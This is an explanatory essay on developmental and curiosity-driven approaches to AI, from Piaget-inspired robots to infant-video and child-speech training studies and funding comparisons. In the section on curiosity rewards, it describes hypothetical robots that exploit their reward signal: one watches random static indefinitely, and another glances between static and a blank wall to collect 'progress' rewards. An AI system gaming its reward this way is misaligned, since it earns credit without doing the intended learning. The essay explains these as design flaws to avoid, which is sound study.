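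Many laboratories have taught iCubs skills such as grasping, using tools and shooting a toy bow. But they usually started each new experiment with a fresh program, so no single iCub has built up skills over years as a child does.

### What was missing in 2011

The case for the developmental route depends on abilities that keep building on one another, and Guerin concluded that no system had convincingly developed abilities in this way. He used one of Piaget's examples to show what was missing. A baby who sees someone use a stick to pull a toy closer may try to copy it, but at first only hits the toy. The toy sometimes moves a little nearer, but the baby can't interpret the movement, so it learns nothing from it. A few months later, the same baby notices which hits help and adjusts its next ones until the toy is within reach.

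The baby turns an old skill, hitting, into a new one, and it can do so because its other skills have developed enough for it to notice something that was there all along. Guerin found no machine that did both. Most of the robots he surveyed learned some simple skills and then combined them in a way their designers had planned, and they usually stopped at two levels of skill.

Guerin thought the machines' worlds were partly to blame. A child comes to understand containers by learning that things can stick out of them, leak from them or be too big for them. A program that receives only the label "inside" or "outside" can't discover any of this. Benjamin Kuipers and his students did start from raw signals. In their 1997 work, the robot wasn't told what its sensors were. It grouped the ones that gave similar readings, worked out roughly how they were arranged, and eventually learned to follow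 walls. But nobody had combined this kind of learning with the more abstract learning of Drescher's baby.

Researchers also couldn't tell whose method was best, because almost everyone used a different world. Guerin suggested building richer simulated worlds and following the order in which human infants learn, since that order is known to work. He admitted that psychologists still disagreed about much of that order.

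### Rewards for curiosity

The simplest form of intrinsic motivation rewards surprise. The robot predicts what will happen, and its reward is the size of its mistake:

reward = prediction error

This makes it look for things it doesn't yet understand, but some things can't be understood. Suppose a robot can either roll a ball and predict which way it will go, or watch static on a television and predict whether a particular dot will be black or white. The dots are random, so about half its predictions about them will be wrong however long it watches.

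| Round of practice | Ball: wrong predictions | Ball: progress | Static: wrong predictions | Static: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | – | 50% | – |
| 2 | 30% | 10 points | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 20% | 10 points | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 12% | 8 points | 50% | 0 |
| 5 | 7% | 5 points | 50% | 0 |
| 6 | 5% | 2 points | 50% | 0 |
| 7 | 5% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

A robot rewarded for surprise gets 50 for each round of television static and at most 40 for the ball. Once it has tried both, it watches the television for ever. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. Learning makes the problem worse, because the robot gets less reward from the ball as it comes to understand it better.

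The usual solution is to reward learning progress, which is how much the error has fallen:

reward = average error in earlier tries − average error in recent tries

Now the static gives the robot no reward, and the robot plays with the ball until round 7, when it has learned nearly all it can from it. It then moves on to something else.

The robot has to measure progress separately for each kind of activity. If it compared its latest errors with the ones just before, it could turn from the static to a blank wall, see its error rate fall from 50% to zero, and count this as learning. It could then keep earning rewards by looking back and forth. Chance can also look like progress, because in 100 guesses about static, the number of mistakes typically differs from 50 by about 5. Averaging over more guesses helps, but the robot then takes longer to notice that it has stopped learning. It may also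 give up on a skill, such as playing the violin, in which the first signs of progress take a long time to appear.

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues tested learning progress in 2007 on an Aibo, Sony's robot dog. They put it on a play mat with one object it could bite and another it could hit. The program kept a record for each group of similar situations and split a group in two once it contained 250 examples. The Aibo first spent its time looking around, then concentrated on biting, and later on hitting. It began by biting at anything, and learned to bite the right object only after learning to look at objects.

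Nobody had programmed that order, although the team had supplied the basic movements. Oudeyer and Smith (2016) argue in *How Evolution May Work Through Curiosity-Driven Developmental Process* that curiosity alone can produce ordered stages of development. If so, an engineer wouldn't have to schedule a child machine's development. Guerin was impressed but pointed out that the Aibo moved on because an activity had stopped being rewarding, whereas Piaget's infants move on because a new skill lets them see something they couldn't see before.

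Later researchers have applied the same measure to other choices. Nguyen (2024), in *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks*, describes learners that use their own progress to decide whether to practise alone or ask for a demonstration, and which of several teachers to ask. Such a learner needs fewer demonstrations and is less affected by a bad teacher. Others have modelled babbling as infants' curiosity about their own voices. *Computational and Robotic Models of Early Language Development* (2019) observes that infants can't have learned their systematic experiments with sound by imitation, because the adults around them don't do anything similar.

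### The Okinawa robots

The most informative recent experiment is in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025), which appeared in Science Advances in July 2026. The three researchers, at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), simulated a robot that looks like a small truck crane, with two wheels, an arm, 16 touch sensors and a 16-by-16-pixel camera. It had to obey commands such as "push red pillar left", built from six verbs, six colours and five shapes. The robot practised 60 of the 180 possible commands, and the team tested it on the other 120.

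In each trial, the robot faced two objects and had up to 30 steps to carry out a command. A second voice named whatever goal the robot achieved, even if it was not the one commanded. The robot earned rewards for carrying out the command, for varying its movements, and for curiosity.

The curiosity reward differs slightly from both rewards in the television example. Before each observation, the robot's model of the world assigns probabilities to the possible hidden states of its surroundings, and afterwards it revises them. The reward is the size of the revision:

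curiosity = KL(beliefs after looking, beliefs before looking)

KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the robot's model gives an object equal chances of being a pole or a cone, and the robot then sees clearly that it's a pole, the divergence is 0.69. If the model had already given the pole a 99% chance, the divergence would be only 0.01. The robot learns to act in ways that make these changes in probability large, but its model learns to reduce them by predicting better, so the robot has to keep finding new things to try.

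Herald Business described this as giving points for wrong predictions, which would reward the robot for watching static. The formula should prevent that. Remembering one random picture doesn't help predict the next, so seeing one shouldn't change the model's beliefs. A television that switched channels at random might still keep the robot watching, because knowing the current channel does help predict the next picture, and every switch would cause another large revision. The robot's arena contained nothing like this, so the experiment didn't test it.

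After 60,000 rounds of training, robots with full curiosity carried out 85.1% of the commands they had never practised, compared with 41% for robots without it. After another 60,000 rounds, the robots without curiosity reached 80.8%. Curiosity therefore roughly halved the training the robots needed, but they could learn to generalize without it.

Vocabulary size made an even bigger difference. With only four verbs, four colours and three shapes, curious robots succeeded on 29% of new commands. Tinker and colleagues conclude that a richer set of combinations helps a learner work out what each word means. That is plausible, but the robots with the small vocabulary also practised only 16 commands, so they met each colour in about four of them, compared with ten in the full version. The experiment can't separate the effect of more varied words from the effect of more examples of each word.

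Halfway through training, the curious robots often ignored the command and knocked things over. OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language* calls this play-like. The robots were also learning to imagine. In one test, the team let a robot see only the first moment of a trial, then fed it its own predictions instead of sensor readings. The fully trained robot still touched the yellow pillar, but the same robot halfway through training moved towards an object that didn't exist.

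#### Getting worse before getting better

Children learning English often say "went" correctly, then switch to "goed" after they discover the past-tense rule, and later return to "went". Psychologists call this pattern a U-shaped curve. To see whether their robots would show the same pattern, the team swapped the meanings of two commands, so that "watch magenta pillar" meant "be near green pole" and vice versa.

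In nine of ten robots, success on the swapped commands rose, fell and then rose again to a higher level. When the commands kept their ordinary meanings, all ten robots improved steadily. Halfway through training, the network's internal representation of "watch magenta pillar" resembled those of the other "watch" commands, as if the network had applied the general rule. By the end, it resembled those of the "be near" commands. The robots' final success rates on the exceptions ranged from 5% to 90%, averaging 51%.

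The close resemblance to children doesn't show that curiosity or a body is necessary. In the 1980s, David Rumelhart and James McClelland found a U-shaped curve in a simple network that learned English past tenses from a list of verbs. Any learner that memorizes first and finds the rule later may go through the same stages.

The robots weren't fast learners by human standards either. Their sixty thousand trials came to about a thousand for each command they practised. They also started without the months a child spends looking at and handling things before its first words, and they couldn't ask their teacher questions. Jun Tani, who led the study, told OIST that the robots "are not thinking like children".

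### Systems A, B and M

The Okinawa team decided in advance when the robot would act, what it would be curious about and how it would learn from each trial. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (March 2026), Dupoux, LeCun and Malik propose a machine that would make such decisions itself. They describe a design with three parts but report no experiments.

System A learns by observation. It predicts what it will see or hear next, as a language model predicts text, and so builds a compact description of the world. But it can't choose its data and has trouble telling causes from coincidences. System B learns by acting and seeing what happens. It can discover things no one has shown it, but it needs a great many attempts, especially with a body that can move in hundreds of ways.

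Each system can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A can give System B a simplified picture of its surroundings, predict the results of an action before System B tries it, and supply a curiosity reward. System B can turn the head or pick something up to get the data System A needs.

System M controls which of the other two systems learns, from what and when. It works from a few summary signals rather than the pictures and sounds themselves. These signals include how uncertain the predictions are, whether someone is looking at the machine, and how much energy is left. System M uses them to open and close the connections between the senses, the memory and the other two systems. In a toddler with a new toy, for example, System M would first have System B try a few things. When the results stopped improving, it would direct attention to another child who knows how the toy works,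 have System A learn from watching, and then return control to System B. At night it would cut off the senses and have both systems learn from stored memories.

On the scaling route, people choose the data and the order of the training phases, which is the function of System M. Dupoux and colleagues therefore say that current AI has outsourced learning to human experts.

#### The two loops

Systems A and B can't do much until they have learned something from each other, and System M needs sensible signals from both. To find a starting state from which all three can develop, Dupoux and colleagues propose to automate the bilevel optimization that Turing had hoped to do by hand:

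φ_next = the φ that minimizes L(A_0 … A_K, B_0 … B_K)

where

A_0, B_0, M = Init(φ)

A_(i+1), B_(i+1) = Update(M, A_i, B_i, Env)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| φ | The machine's "genes", a set of numbers that specifies how it starts out |
| Init | The procedure that builds a newborn machine from φ |
| A_0, B_0 | Systems A and B at birth |
| M | System M, which stays the same for life |
| Env | The surroundings in which the machine acts and learns |
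| Update | One step of learning, under System M's control |
| A_K, B_K | Systems A and B at the end of life, after K steps |
| L | A score for the whole life, where lower is better |

The second and third lines are the inner loop, in which one machine develops. The first line is the outer loop, which compares whole lifetimes and changes φ. People would write only L and the environments.

In the Okinawa experiment, for example, let φ contain only the strength of the curiosity reward, and let L be the share of new commands that the robot gets wrong at the end of its life. After 60,000 rounds, L is 0.59 without curiosity and 0.149 with it, so the outer loop would keep curiosity. After 120,000 rounds without curiosity, L falls to 0.192, and the advantage would look much smaller. A score taken only at the end can therefore miss the benefit of learning quickly, which is a good reason to score the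 entire life, as the formula allows.

Researchers have run small versions of this search. In 2007 Massimiliano Schembri and colleagues gave simulated robots a childhood, when they practised whatever they found interesting, and an adulthood, when they had to solve set tasks. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the network that decided what was interesting, and kept the versions that led to capable adults. φ would contain far more numbers if it had to specify a whole mind. Dupoux and colleagues expect the outer loop to need millions of simulated lives. The Okinawa robots learned in a world with only two objects, and a million lives as long as theirs would take 60 billion trials.

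The most debatable part of the design is that System M is fixed at birth, since people learn how to learn, for instance at school. Dupoux and colleagues answer that a fixed System M could still support this. For example, if it always directs attention to someone who is pointing or giving instructions, a teacher can guide the machine's learning without changing System M. This would work for being taught, but it is harder to see how it would let a learner discover from experience that they remember more when they test themselves than when they reread.

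### How far such learners had scaled by late 2026

Parts of the design already work well in games. DeepMind's MuZero learned to predict the course of a game and used its predictions to choose moves, which combines Systems A and B. Programs rewarded for curiosity have explored video games in which ordinary rewards are rare. Robots are harder because they can't repeat a task millions of times overnight, and Dupoux and colleagues say that applications of curiosity to robotics "remain limited". In work led by Oudeyer, real robots have learned whole sets of skills by choosing their own goals, according to the French research agency ANR, but each robot learned only particular kinds of skill.

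Most current robotics takes a different approach. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph of more than 300 pages that the Shanghai AI Laboratory released in October, covers developmental robotics in about a page and foundation models in two full chapters. Foundation models are large networks that engineers train in advance on data from many sources and then adapt to a robot. To teach such a robot a new skill, people often operate it by remote control and record the movements. The robot then avoids the hardest part of imitation, working out how to do with its own body what it has seen someone do with theirs, but people have to supply each new skill.

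Some robots have begun to learn a little after they leave the laboratory. Dupoux and colleagues cite papers from 2026 in which robots correct their behaviour while they work, practise by reinforcement learning during use, or switch between several models of the world as conditions change. They regard these methods as minor variations on a rigid system. These robots adjust skills they already have, whereas a child learns an entire language in the course of everyday life.

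No developmental learner can do nearly as many kinds of things as the systems on the scaling route. The curious robots from Okinawa could follow 180 commands about coloured shapes, while GPT-6 Astra can write software and work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. The comparison is uneven because Astra learned from a vast store of human writing and the robots learned from their own 60,000 trials. But nobody has yet shown that a developmental learner keeps gaining new kinds of ability when it gets a bigger network, a richer world and more time to learn. Dupoux and colleagues think machines able to learn broadly and without human help are probably decades away, though they give no calculation to support the estimate.

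## What models learn from a child's own experience

The Okinawa robots had only two objects in front of them at a time. Children live in homes full of objects, with people who talk about what is around them, and cameras can now record much of what a child sees and hears. Researchers can train a network on such recordings and check how much of the child's ability it gains. The network can't act on anything it sees, so these studies leave out an important part of the developmental approach, but they test whether a machine can learn from as little language as a child gets.

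### How big the data gap is

The Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank estimates that toddlers start to speak in sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words (Wilkins, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, 2026). In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) write that children need fewer than 100 million words to acquire a language. The leading laboratories don't publish how much text they train on, but Alibaba said it trained Qwen3, a family of models released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. That is roughly 27 trillion words, since an English token averages about three-quarters of a word.

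| Child | Words heard | Qwen3's training text as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| First sentences, low estimate | 10 million | 2.7 million |
| First sentences, high estimate | 30 million | 900,000 |
| Language acquired, upper limit | 100 million | 270,000 |

A child who hears 10 million words a year would need 2.7 million years to hear as much. Other published ratios are smaller. Warstadt and colleagues say that language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as children, while *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) gives a ratio of 10,000 to 100,000. The ratio depends on the model and the child's age, and training sets have grown quickly.

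The comparison with Qwen3's 27 trillion words overstates how much text a model needs to converse like a toddler, because Qwen3 also learned over a hundred languages, a good deal of law and how to program.

The comparison may also be unfair because it counts only words. Yann LeCun has estimated that a child's optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. Over the roughly 16,000 hours that a four-year-old has been awake, that comes to about 10^14 bytes, about as much as 36 trillion tokens of text. But successive moments of vision are mostly the same, and children born blind learn to talk at close to the usual age, so seeing more can't be the main reason children need so few words. Touch and action may matter more, and so may evolution, which shaped the newborn brain despite the genomic bottleneck.

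### The BabyLM challenge

One way to find out how much of the gap is necessary is to give researchers the same small amount of text and see who can train the best model on it. Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023), in *Call for Papers*, announced BabyLM, a competition with three tracks. Two tracks required entrants to train on a fixed collection of text, 10 million words in one and 100 million in the other, drawn from sources such as transcribed speech and children's stories. The third limited only the amount of text, so entrants could choose their own or add other kinds of data. At the rate Frank gives, a child would hear 100 million words by about age 10.

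Many of the tests use pairs of sentences, such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

The challenge's first round drew over 30 entries. A team from the University of Oslo won both fixed-text tracks with a network that learns by guessing hidden words from the words on either side. Each layer of the network can draw on the output of any earlier layer. According to Warstadt and colleagues, the winning models did better on the challenge's tests than models trained on trillions of words. A learner can therefore get a good grasp of English grammar from about as much language as a child hears.

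Many entrants tried ordering the text from simple to complicated, as a child might encounter it. This mostly failed, although a few entries improved slightly. *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* reordered children's conversations by age and also found that the order made little difference. However, these networks were trained on all their text many times, which may have erased any effect of what came first.

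*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that the winning network learned both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. Entries that used more computation tended to score higher, even though they had no more text than the others. A new track supplied pictures along with words, and no entry in it beat the organizers' baseline models. In 2025 the organizers limited entrants to ten passes through the data and added a track in which a learner could interact with a teacher that adapts its material.

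Frank told MIT Technology Review that training GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on 30 million words gives you "a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid". This is consistent with the BabyLM results, because picking the better of two sentences is much easier than producing one that makes sense. Children also know what their words refer to, such as the juice in "more juice".

### Infant-view video

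The best-known attempt to teach a network what words refer to used recordings from one Australian boy, Sam. MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI how kids* (2024) describes the study, which Wai Keen Vong led at New York University. Sam wore a helmet camera on and off from the age of six months until just after his second birthday, recording 61 hours, about 1% of his waking life. Vong's team trained a network on 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances, training it to match words with the frames that accompanied them and to separate mismatched pairs.

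The network picked the right one of four frames from Sam's own videos about 62% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy was only about 35% on clean photographs of objects from elsewhere, so much of what it had learned about the objects in Sam's videos did not carry over to other objects of the same kind.

Two years later, *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test with far more data. Entrants to its challenge train a model on BabyView, 863 hours of video from head cameras worn by young children. They may not use any other data, or a network already trained on other pictures. The main test has more than 3,700 trials in ten tasks, which cover nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of sentence structure. Its words come from the model's own training data, so a model can't fail simply because a word was missing from that data.

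Lin and colleagues trained two standard designs as a starting point for entrants. The contrastive design learns to tell matching pairs of pictures and sentences from mismatched ones, much as Vong's network did. The generative design learns to describe pictures. They also trained both on three other collections of similar size. To measure how well the words fit the pictures, they had an existing model rate each real pair, then rate the same pictures and sentences after shuffling them into random pairs. A score of 0 means the real pairs fit no better than random ones, and 1 is the highest possible score.

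| Training data | Fit of words and pictures | Contrastive model | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video from infants' cameras | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Video from adults' cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Photographs with captions | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

The models trained on infants' video scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they learned almost nothing about what words mean. Lin and colleagues trained these small models themselves, though DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil* presents the result as a failure of today's most advanced models. Four existing models trained on web data scored 79% to 93% on the same kind of test.

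Parents rarely describe what their child is looking at. In one frame from Sam's videos, he looks at a shape sorter while a parent says, "You like the string." Lin and colleagues blame the low scores on this loose connection between words and images, and tested the idea by mixing up the captions of the photographs. When half the captions were wrong, the contrastive model's score fell only from 66.5% to 64.6%, and when all were wrong it fell to 48.8%.

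The same experiment suggests that loose connections between speech and picture aren't the whole explanation. With three-quarters of the captions wrong, the model still scored 61.2%, well above the 53.6% from infants' video. Fewer than a quarter of the utterances in BabyView may match the picture, or it may also matter that the utterances average five words and that the same few rooms keep appearing.

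Networks learned a good deal from either the transcripts or the frames in the infants' data alone. A network trained only on the transcripts scored about 72% on language tests where guessing gives 50%. One trained only on the frames scored about 51 on a set of object-recognition tests, where guessing gives about 2 and a standard vision model trained on far more pictures gets 76. Training on words and pictures together did not improve language or object recognition, and often made them worse.

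The models can find patterns in speech and in pictures, but they can't reliably connect the two. Lin and colleagues suggest that a better learner would follow a speaker's gaze, link words to actions, and connect a remark to something that happened a minute ago or is about to happen. None of the baseline models does any of this, and the results don't show which of these abilities would help most.

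### The First 1,000 Days

Sam's camera missed 99% of his waking hours. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, studied what happens when a network is trained on nearly everything a child hears. The team, led by Uri Hasson at Princeton, installed cameras and microphones in the homes of 15 American families and recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day over roughly the first thousand days of each child's life. The team's March preprint covers eight of the children. *Science* has since published the study, according to Кузнецова–Фантони (2026), in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*.

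Software found the minutes when each child was present and transcribed the nearby speech, between 6 and 27 million words per child. The homes were far too noisy for the network to be trained on the original sound, so the team used a speech synthesizer to read the transcripts aloud in eight women's voices, one modelled on the child's mother. This removed television noise, overlapping speech, and the sing-song tone that adults use with babies.

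That simplification qualifies the claim that the network started with no knowledge of language. The network's own connections started out random, but the transcriber and the synthesizer had learned from far more speech than any child hears, and together they had already picked out the words and pronounced them clearly.

#### From sounds to words

The network's encoder gives every 20 milliseconds of sound one of 512 labels, which it learns on its own by grouping similar sounds. Its decoder learns to predict the next label from the ones before it. If someone says "Where's your blan-", a well-trained decoder should predict the labels for "-ket" with high confidence. The team counts a word as learned when the decoder predicts its sounds confidently and correctly in at least 15 places.

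The team trained the network on each day's speech in chronological order. The amount rose from two hours a day in early infancy to eight by 14 months. The team also held back the decoder's learning at first, so that the encoder's labels could stabilize before the decoder began learning to find words in them.

The network hardly learned any words when it went through each day's speech only once, even though it received about 10 million words a year from the home of one child, whom the team calls Coral. The team then added something like the replay that brains carry out during sleep. At the end of each day, the network went over speech sampled from earlier days, with recent days more likely to be chosen. The sample was as large as that day's speech, and the network repeated it many times. It still learned poorly with up to five exposures a day, but 25 to 30 were enough, and more brought little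 further benefit.

To reach 25 exposures, a child who hears eight hours of speech a day would have to replay 192 hours of speech each night. To fit that into twelve hours of sleep, the brain would have to replay speech at 16 times normal speed without a break. Rats do replay maze runs much faster than they ran them, but only in short bursts. The result supports the idea that a learner needs to revisit its experience, but the amount of replay the network needed suggests that it learns much less from each hearing than a child does.

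#### Results for eight children

Linguists divide American English into about 39 phonemes, sounds that distinguish one word from another. By about 15 months, Coral's network had learned 38 of them, all but the rare sound in the middle of "measure". Networks for the other children learned between 36 and 38, mostly by 12 to 15 months. The standard was fairly generous, since a phoneme counted as learned once 30% of its occurrences received labels that belonged mainly to that phoneme.

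The team measured vocabulary with a standard checklist on which parents mark the words their child understands. At 12 months Coral understood 97 of the 649 words, and her network had learned 91. By 24 months both had learned nearly the whole list, though Coral's figure of 632 is estimated from a curve because her parents stopped reporting comprehension at 16 months. Her network had also learned thousands of words that weren't on the list. Across the eight children, child and network reached each stage of vocabulary growth an average of 22 days apart.

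One child, Beryl, understood more than 150 words at eight months, according to her parents. Her network did not reach that number until 11 months, and in this case the parents' report is the more likely source of the mismatch.

The match also depended on nearly complete recordings. With 30% of the daily speech, about 2.6 hours, Coral's network learned only 80 words from the checklist by 24 months, and with 10% it learned none. Many children hear no more than 2.6 hours of speech a day and still understand hundreds of words by their second birthday. The network might have done better if the team had adjusted its settings for the smaller amount of speech, which no one has to do for a child.

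#### What the team adjusted for each child

The children reached half the checklist at ages ranging from 12 to 22 months, and the networks matched those ages closely. However, the team had used each child's progress to fit three settings in the network, so the match was not a prediction from what the child heard alone.

The first is how often the network changes its connections. The team set it so that the network would have made about 100,000 updates by the time the child understood 50 words:

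updates per hour of speech = 100,000 / (hours heard by then × exposures per day)

Suppose one child understands 50 words after hearing 960 hours of speech, and another needs 1,800 hours. With 25 exposures a day, the first child's network makes 4.2 updates per hour, and the second child's makes 2.2 because that child learns more slowly.

The team also chose the number of daily exposures, from 25, 30, 35 or 40, to get the best match. The last setting determines when the decoder starts to learn quickly, and the team tied it to the age at which the child knew half the words. The close agreement about that age is therefore largely a result of this choice. The speed of learning around the halfway point is a better test because the team didn't set it directly. The networks matched the children only partly on this measure, tending to start late and then catch up.

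To make a real prediction, researchers would need to fix the settings using some of the children, then use only the other children's recordings to forecast their learning. Until someone does this, the study shows that one design can be tuned to follow eight different children, but not that differences in what they heard explain why some learned earlier.

This objection still leaves the finding that a general learner can discover most of the sounds of English, and the forms of thousands of words, from the speech in one home. Some linguists have thought this would need inborn knowledge of language. But the network learned only the forms of words, not their meanings. It can predict how "blanket" ends without having learned that blankets are warm. The parents were reporting which words their children understood, so the two curves measure different achievements even if they match.

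### Learning physics from video

Babies also learn how objects behave, and researchers can test a network for this in almost the same way as they test infants. They show it a possible event and an impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. Infants in the swinging-screen experiment looked longer at the impossible event. For a network that predicts video, the prediction error should rise instead, and researchers treat this as surprise.

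DeepMind's PLATO, published in 2022, learned from simple videos of balls and blocks. The Swaddle's *Researchers Develop AI That Can Think Like a Human Baby* reports that it then showed surprise when objects vanished or passed through each other, even objects it hadn't seen before. But PLATO's designers had supplied it with information about which parts of each picture belonged to which object, and a comparable network without this information did much worse. The PLATO paper claims only that a system can learn some ideas in intuitive physics by watching, which leaves open whether it could learn the idea of an object too.

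Meta's V-JEPA learned from ordinary video, without labeled objects, by predicting hidden parts of a clip. It predicted an abstract summary of the missing part instead of every pixel, so it didn't have to predict the position of each leaf on a tree. In a 2025 study, it identified the physically impossible event in 98% of video pairs on one benchmark, but only about 62% on another based on experiments with infants. Networks that predicted pixels did much worse. A V-JEPA model trained on only about a week of video still did better than chance.

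This is evidence against the view that a learner must start with core knowledge about objects. The evidence is limited because many of the test videos are simple, and a network can do well on them by noticing small irregularities. Later in 2025 Meta released a harder benchmark with more realistic scenes. Most models, including V-JEPA's successor, scored near chance, while people got nearly everything right. Newer models may do better. DonanımHaber reports that Frank's group at Stanford has since trained a new kind of model on infants' video, and that it learns how objects move and affect one another better than earlier models did.

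Infants may need little visual experience to tell categories of objects apart. Technology Networks' *Babies Can Categorize Objects in Their Brains Earlier Than Previously Thought* describes a 2026 study that scanned 130 two-month-olds while they looked at pictures of things such as cats, trees and shopping carts. The babies' brain activity already differed by category. A two-month-old has been awake for perhaps 500 hours, fewer than BabyView contains. Either babies learn such categories very quickly, or they start with something that makes them easy to learn, and the scans don't show which.

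### Why a child's learning curve is weak evidence about scaling

Suppose a program counts how often each word occurs in the speech it receives, and marks a word as learned after a thousand occurrences. Its vocabulary will grow as it receives more speech, with common words learned before rare ones. Adjusting the threshold could make it reach half the checklist at the same age as any particular child. In 2007 the psychologist Bob McMurray showed that very simple models of this sort reproduce the sudden acceleration in toddlers' vocabulary growth. Matching that growth therefore gives no reason to expect that a program could go on to learn a subject such as chemistry, as a child can.

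The Princeton network is far more capable than a counter, but the resemblance between its curve and a child's doesn't show that. General intelligence depends on using what has been learned to learn other things. A three-year-old uses the words she knows to ask about ones she doesn't, and later uses reading to learn things that nobody around her knows. So far, none of these studies has shown that learning more words makes a network better at learning something else.

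It is also unclear what researchers would scale up, because a learner restricted to one childhood has a fixed supply of experience, while developers on the scaling route can add more text. Extra replay stopped helping Coral's network after about 30 exposures a day. A larger network might learn more from the same recordings, and there is enough computing power to try this, since training the current network for 30 months of simulated life takes 42 hours on a single chip. Recordings that continued to the age of six would be more informative, because they would show whether early learning makes later learning faster.

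A network trained on recordings also can't point at things it can't yet identify, however much footage it has. In work Oppenheimer describes, the psychologist Chen Yu tracked the eyes of parents and toddlers as they read picture books together. The toddlers learned a word more efficiently when they did the pointing themselves than when they followed a parent's finger. A head camera captures where the child pointed and what the parent said in reply, so a network trained on the video still benefits from that child's choices.

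Raviv and colleagues hope eventually to build an agent with a body that acts and learns from the results. Such an agent couldn't learn this way from recordings of Coral's home, however complete, because nothing in the video would move when it reached for the blanket. It would need a robot body or a simulated home, and people willing to respond to it.

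## Is the developmental route neglected?

Few people are trying to build an agent that grows up among people, and supporters of the developmental route often call it neglected. They can mean any of three things:

1. Hardly anyone works on it.
2. It gets far less work and money than other routes.
3. It gets less than its promise deserves.

You can count the papers, people and grants for each route to check whether few people work on the developmental one and how it compares with the others. Whether it gets less than it deserves is harder to judge, because that depends on how likely it is to succeed and what an extra researcher or an extra million dollars would add. An approach that can't succeed, such as building a perpetual-motion machine, isn't neglected just because few people work on it.

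### Four days in Prague

The best place to start counting is the conference that IEEE RAS's *IEEE International Conference on Development and Learning (ICDL)* calls the field's premier gathering. ICDL's *Conference Program* (2025) lists at least 34 talks and 78 posters for a four-day meeting in Prague. There were fewer full papers, because ICDL also accepted one-page abstracts of unfinished work as posters. dblp's *ICDL 2024* lists 41 papers for the previous year's meeting in Austin.

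Much of this work isn't about machines that learn. Judging by their titles, at least 12 of the 34 talks in Prague were about children or their parents, and three of the posters were about artificial arms and hands. Only six of the 112 titles mention curiosity, intrinsic rewards, motivation or open-ended learning in a machine. Others refer to related work without using those words. One talk described a simulated infant whose body and senses develop, and another described a robot that picks goals to practise in a way modelled on babbling.

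Researchers also often build baby robots to learn about babies, which is worthwhile but isn't an attempt to reach AGI. Matej Hoffmann, who chaired the Prague meeting, has a Czech Science Foundation grant for a project called ROBOTBABY. Its purpose is to understand how infants come to know their own bodies, according to Czech Technical University in Prague's *Workshop on Understanding infant body know-how development through baby humanoid robots*.

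NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, is much bigger than the International Conference on Development and Learning (ICDL). *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers for its main track. NeurIPS (2025) counted about 26,000 registrations, compared with 1,354 attendees in 2010. ICDL ran one talk at a time, so it probably drew a few hundred people at most. It offered the winners of its two research challenges a prize of $150.

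NeurIPS therefore had about 47 papers for every talk or poster at ICDL. If ICDL had about as many full papers in 2025 as in 2024, the ratio for full papers was nearer 130 to 1. But most NeurIPS papers aren't about any route to AGI. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists the keyword "Large Language Models" on 201 papers and "LLM" on 137. Together that is at most 338 papers, about 6% of those accepted and three times the ICDL total. This surely undercounts papers on language models, since authors choose their own keywords and many will have used others. The large laboratories also don't publish much of their most important work. So the gap in research papers is somewhere between three to one and 130 to one, depending on what you count, and the gap in money is much larger.

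### What governments and companies have spent

The European Union's grant for the iCub robot was about €8.5 million over roughly five years. By academic standards the money was well spent, because many laboratories went on to use the design it paid for. By comparison, OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025 that they intended to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years. That averages $125 billion a year, more than 50,000 times the yearly iCub grant.

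The comparison isn't quite fair, because the $500 billion was a plan and data centres mostly serve paying customers, while the iCub grant paid only for research. But even if just one dollar in a hundred went on research, the scaling route would still get hundreds of times as much each year from this one project as the developmental route got from the iCub grant.

The American defence research agency DARPA came closer to funding the developmental route directly. In 2018 it announced Machine Common Sense, a programme with two parts. In the first, teams built models meant to learn about objects, places and other agents as infants do in their first 18 months, and testers used methods from experiments on babies. In the second, a system was meant to learn common sense by reading the web. The programme was part of a wider AI campaign for which DARPA announced more than $2 billion, so the work on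 infant-like learning can have received only a small share of that money.

DARPA was in effect funding two routes to the same ability, modeling infants and learning from text. Learning from text was more successful, at least commercially, because language models trained on web text soon answered common-sense questions well enough to sell. This makes it harder to persuade a sponsor to fund more infant models, though it doesn't show that they were a bad idea.

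### The other small routes

Every other route has few researchers compared with scaling. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. The ICDL programme lists around four authors for each talk or poster, or perhaps 400 names in total, but some names repeat and many of those people study children. The developmental route therefore seems to have roughly as many researchers as brain emulation.

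| Route | A sign of its size | Why the figure misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025; a $500 billion plan for data centres | Most of the papers aren't about AGI, and the data centres mostly serve customers |
| Developmental | At least 112 talks and posters at ICDL 2025 | Many are about children, and related work appears elsewhere |
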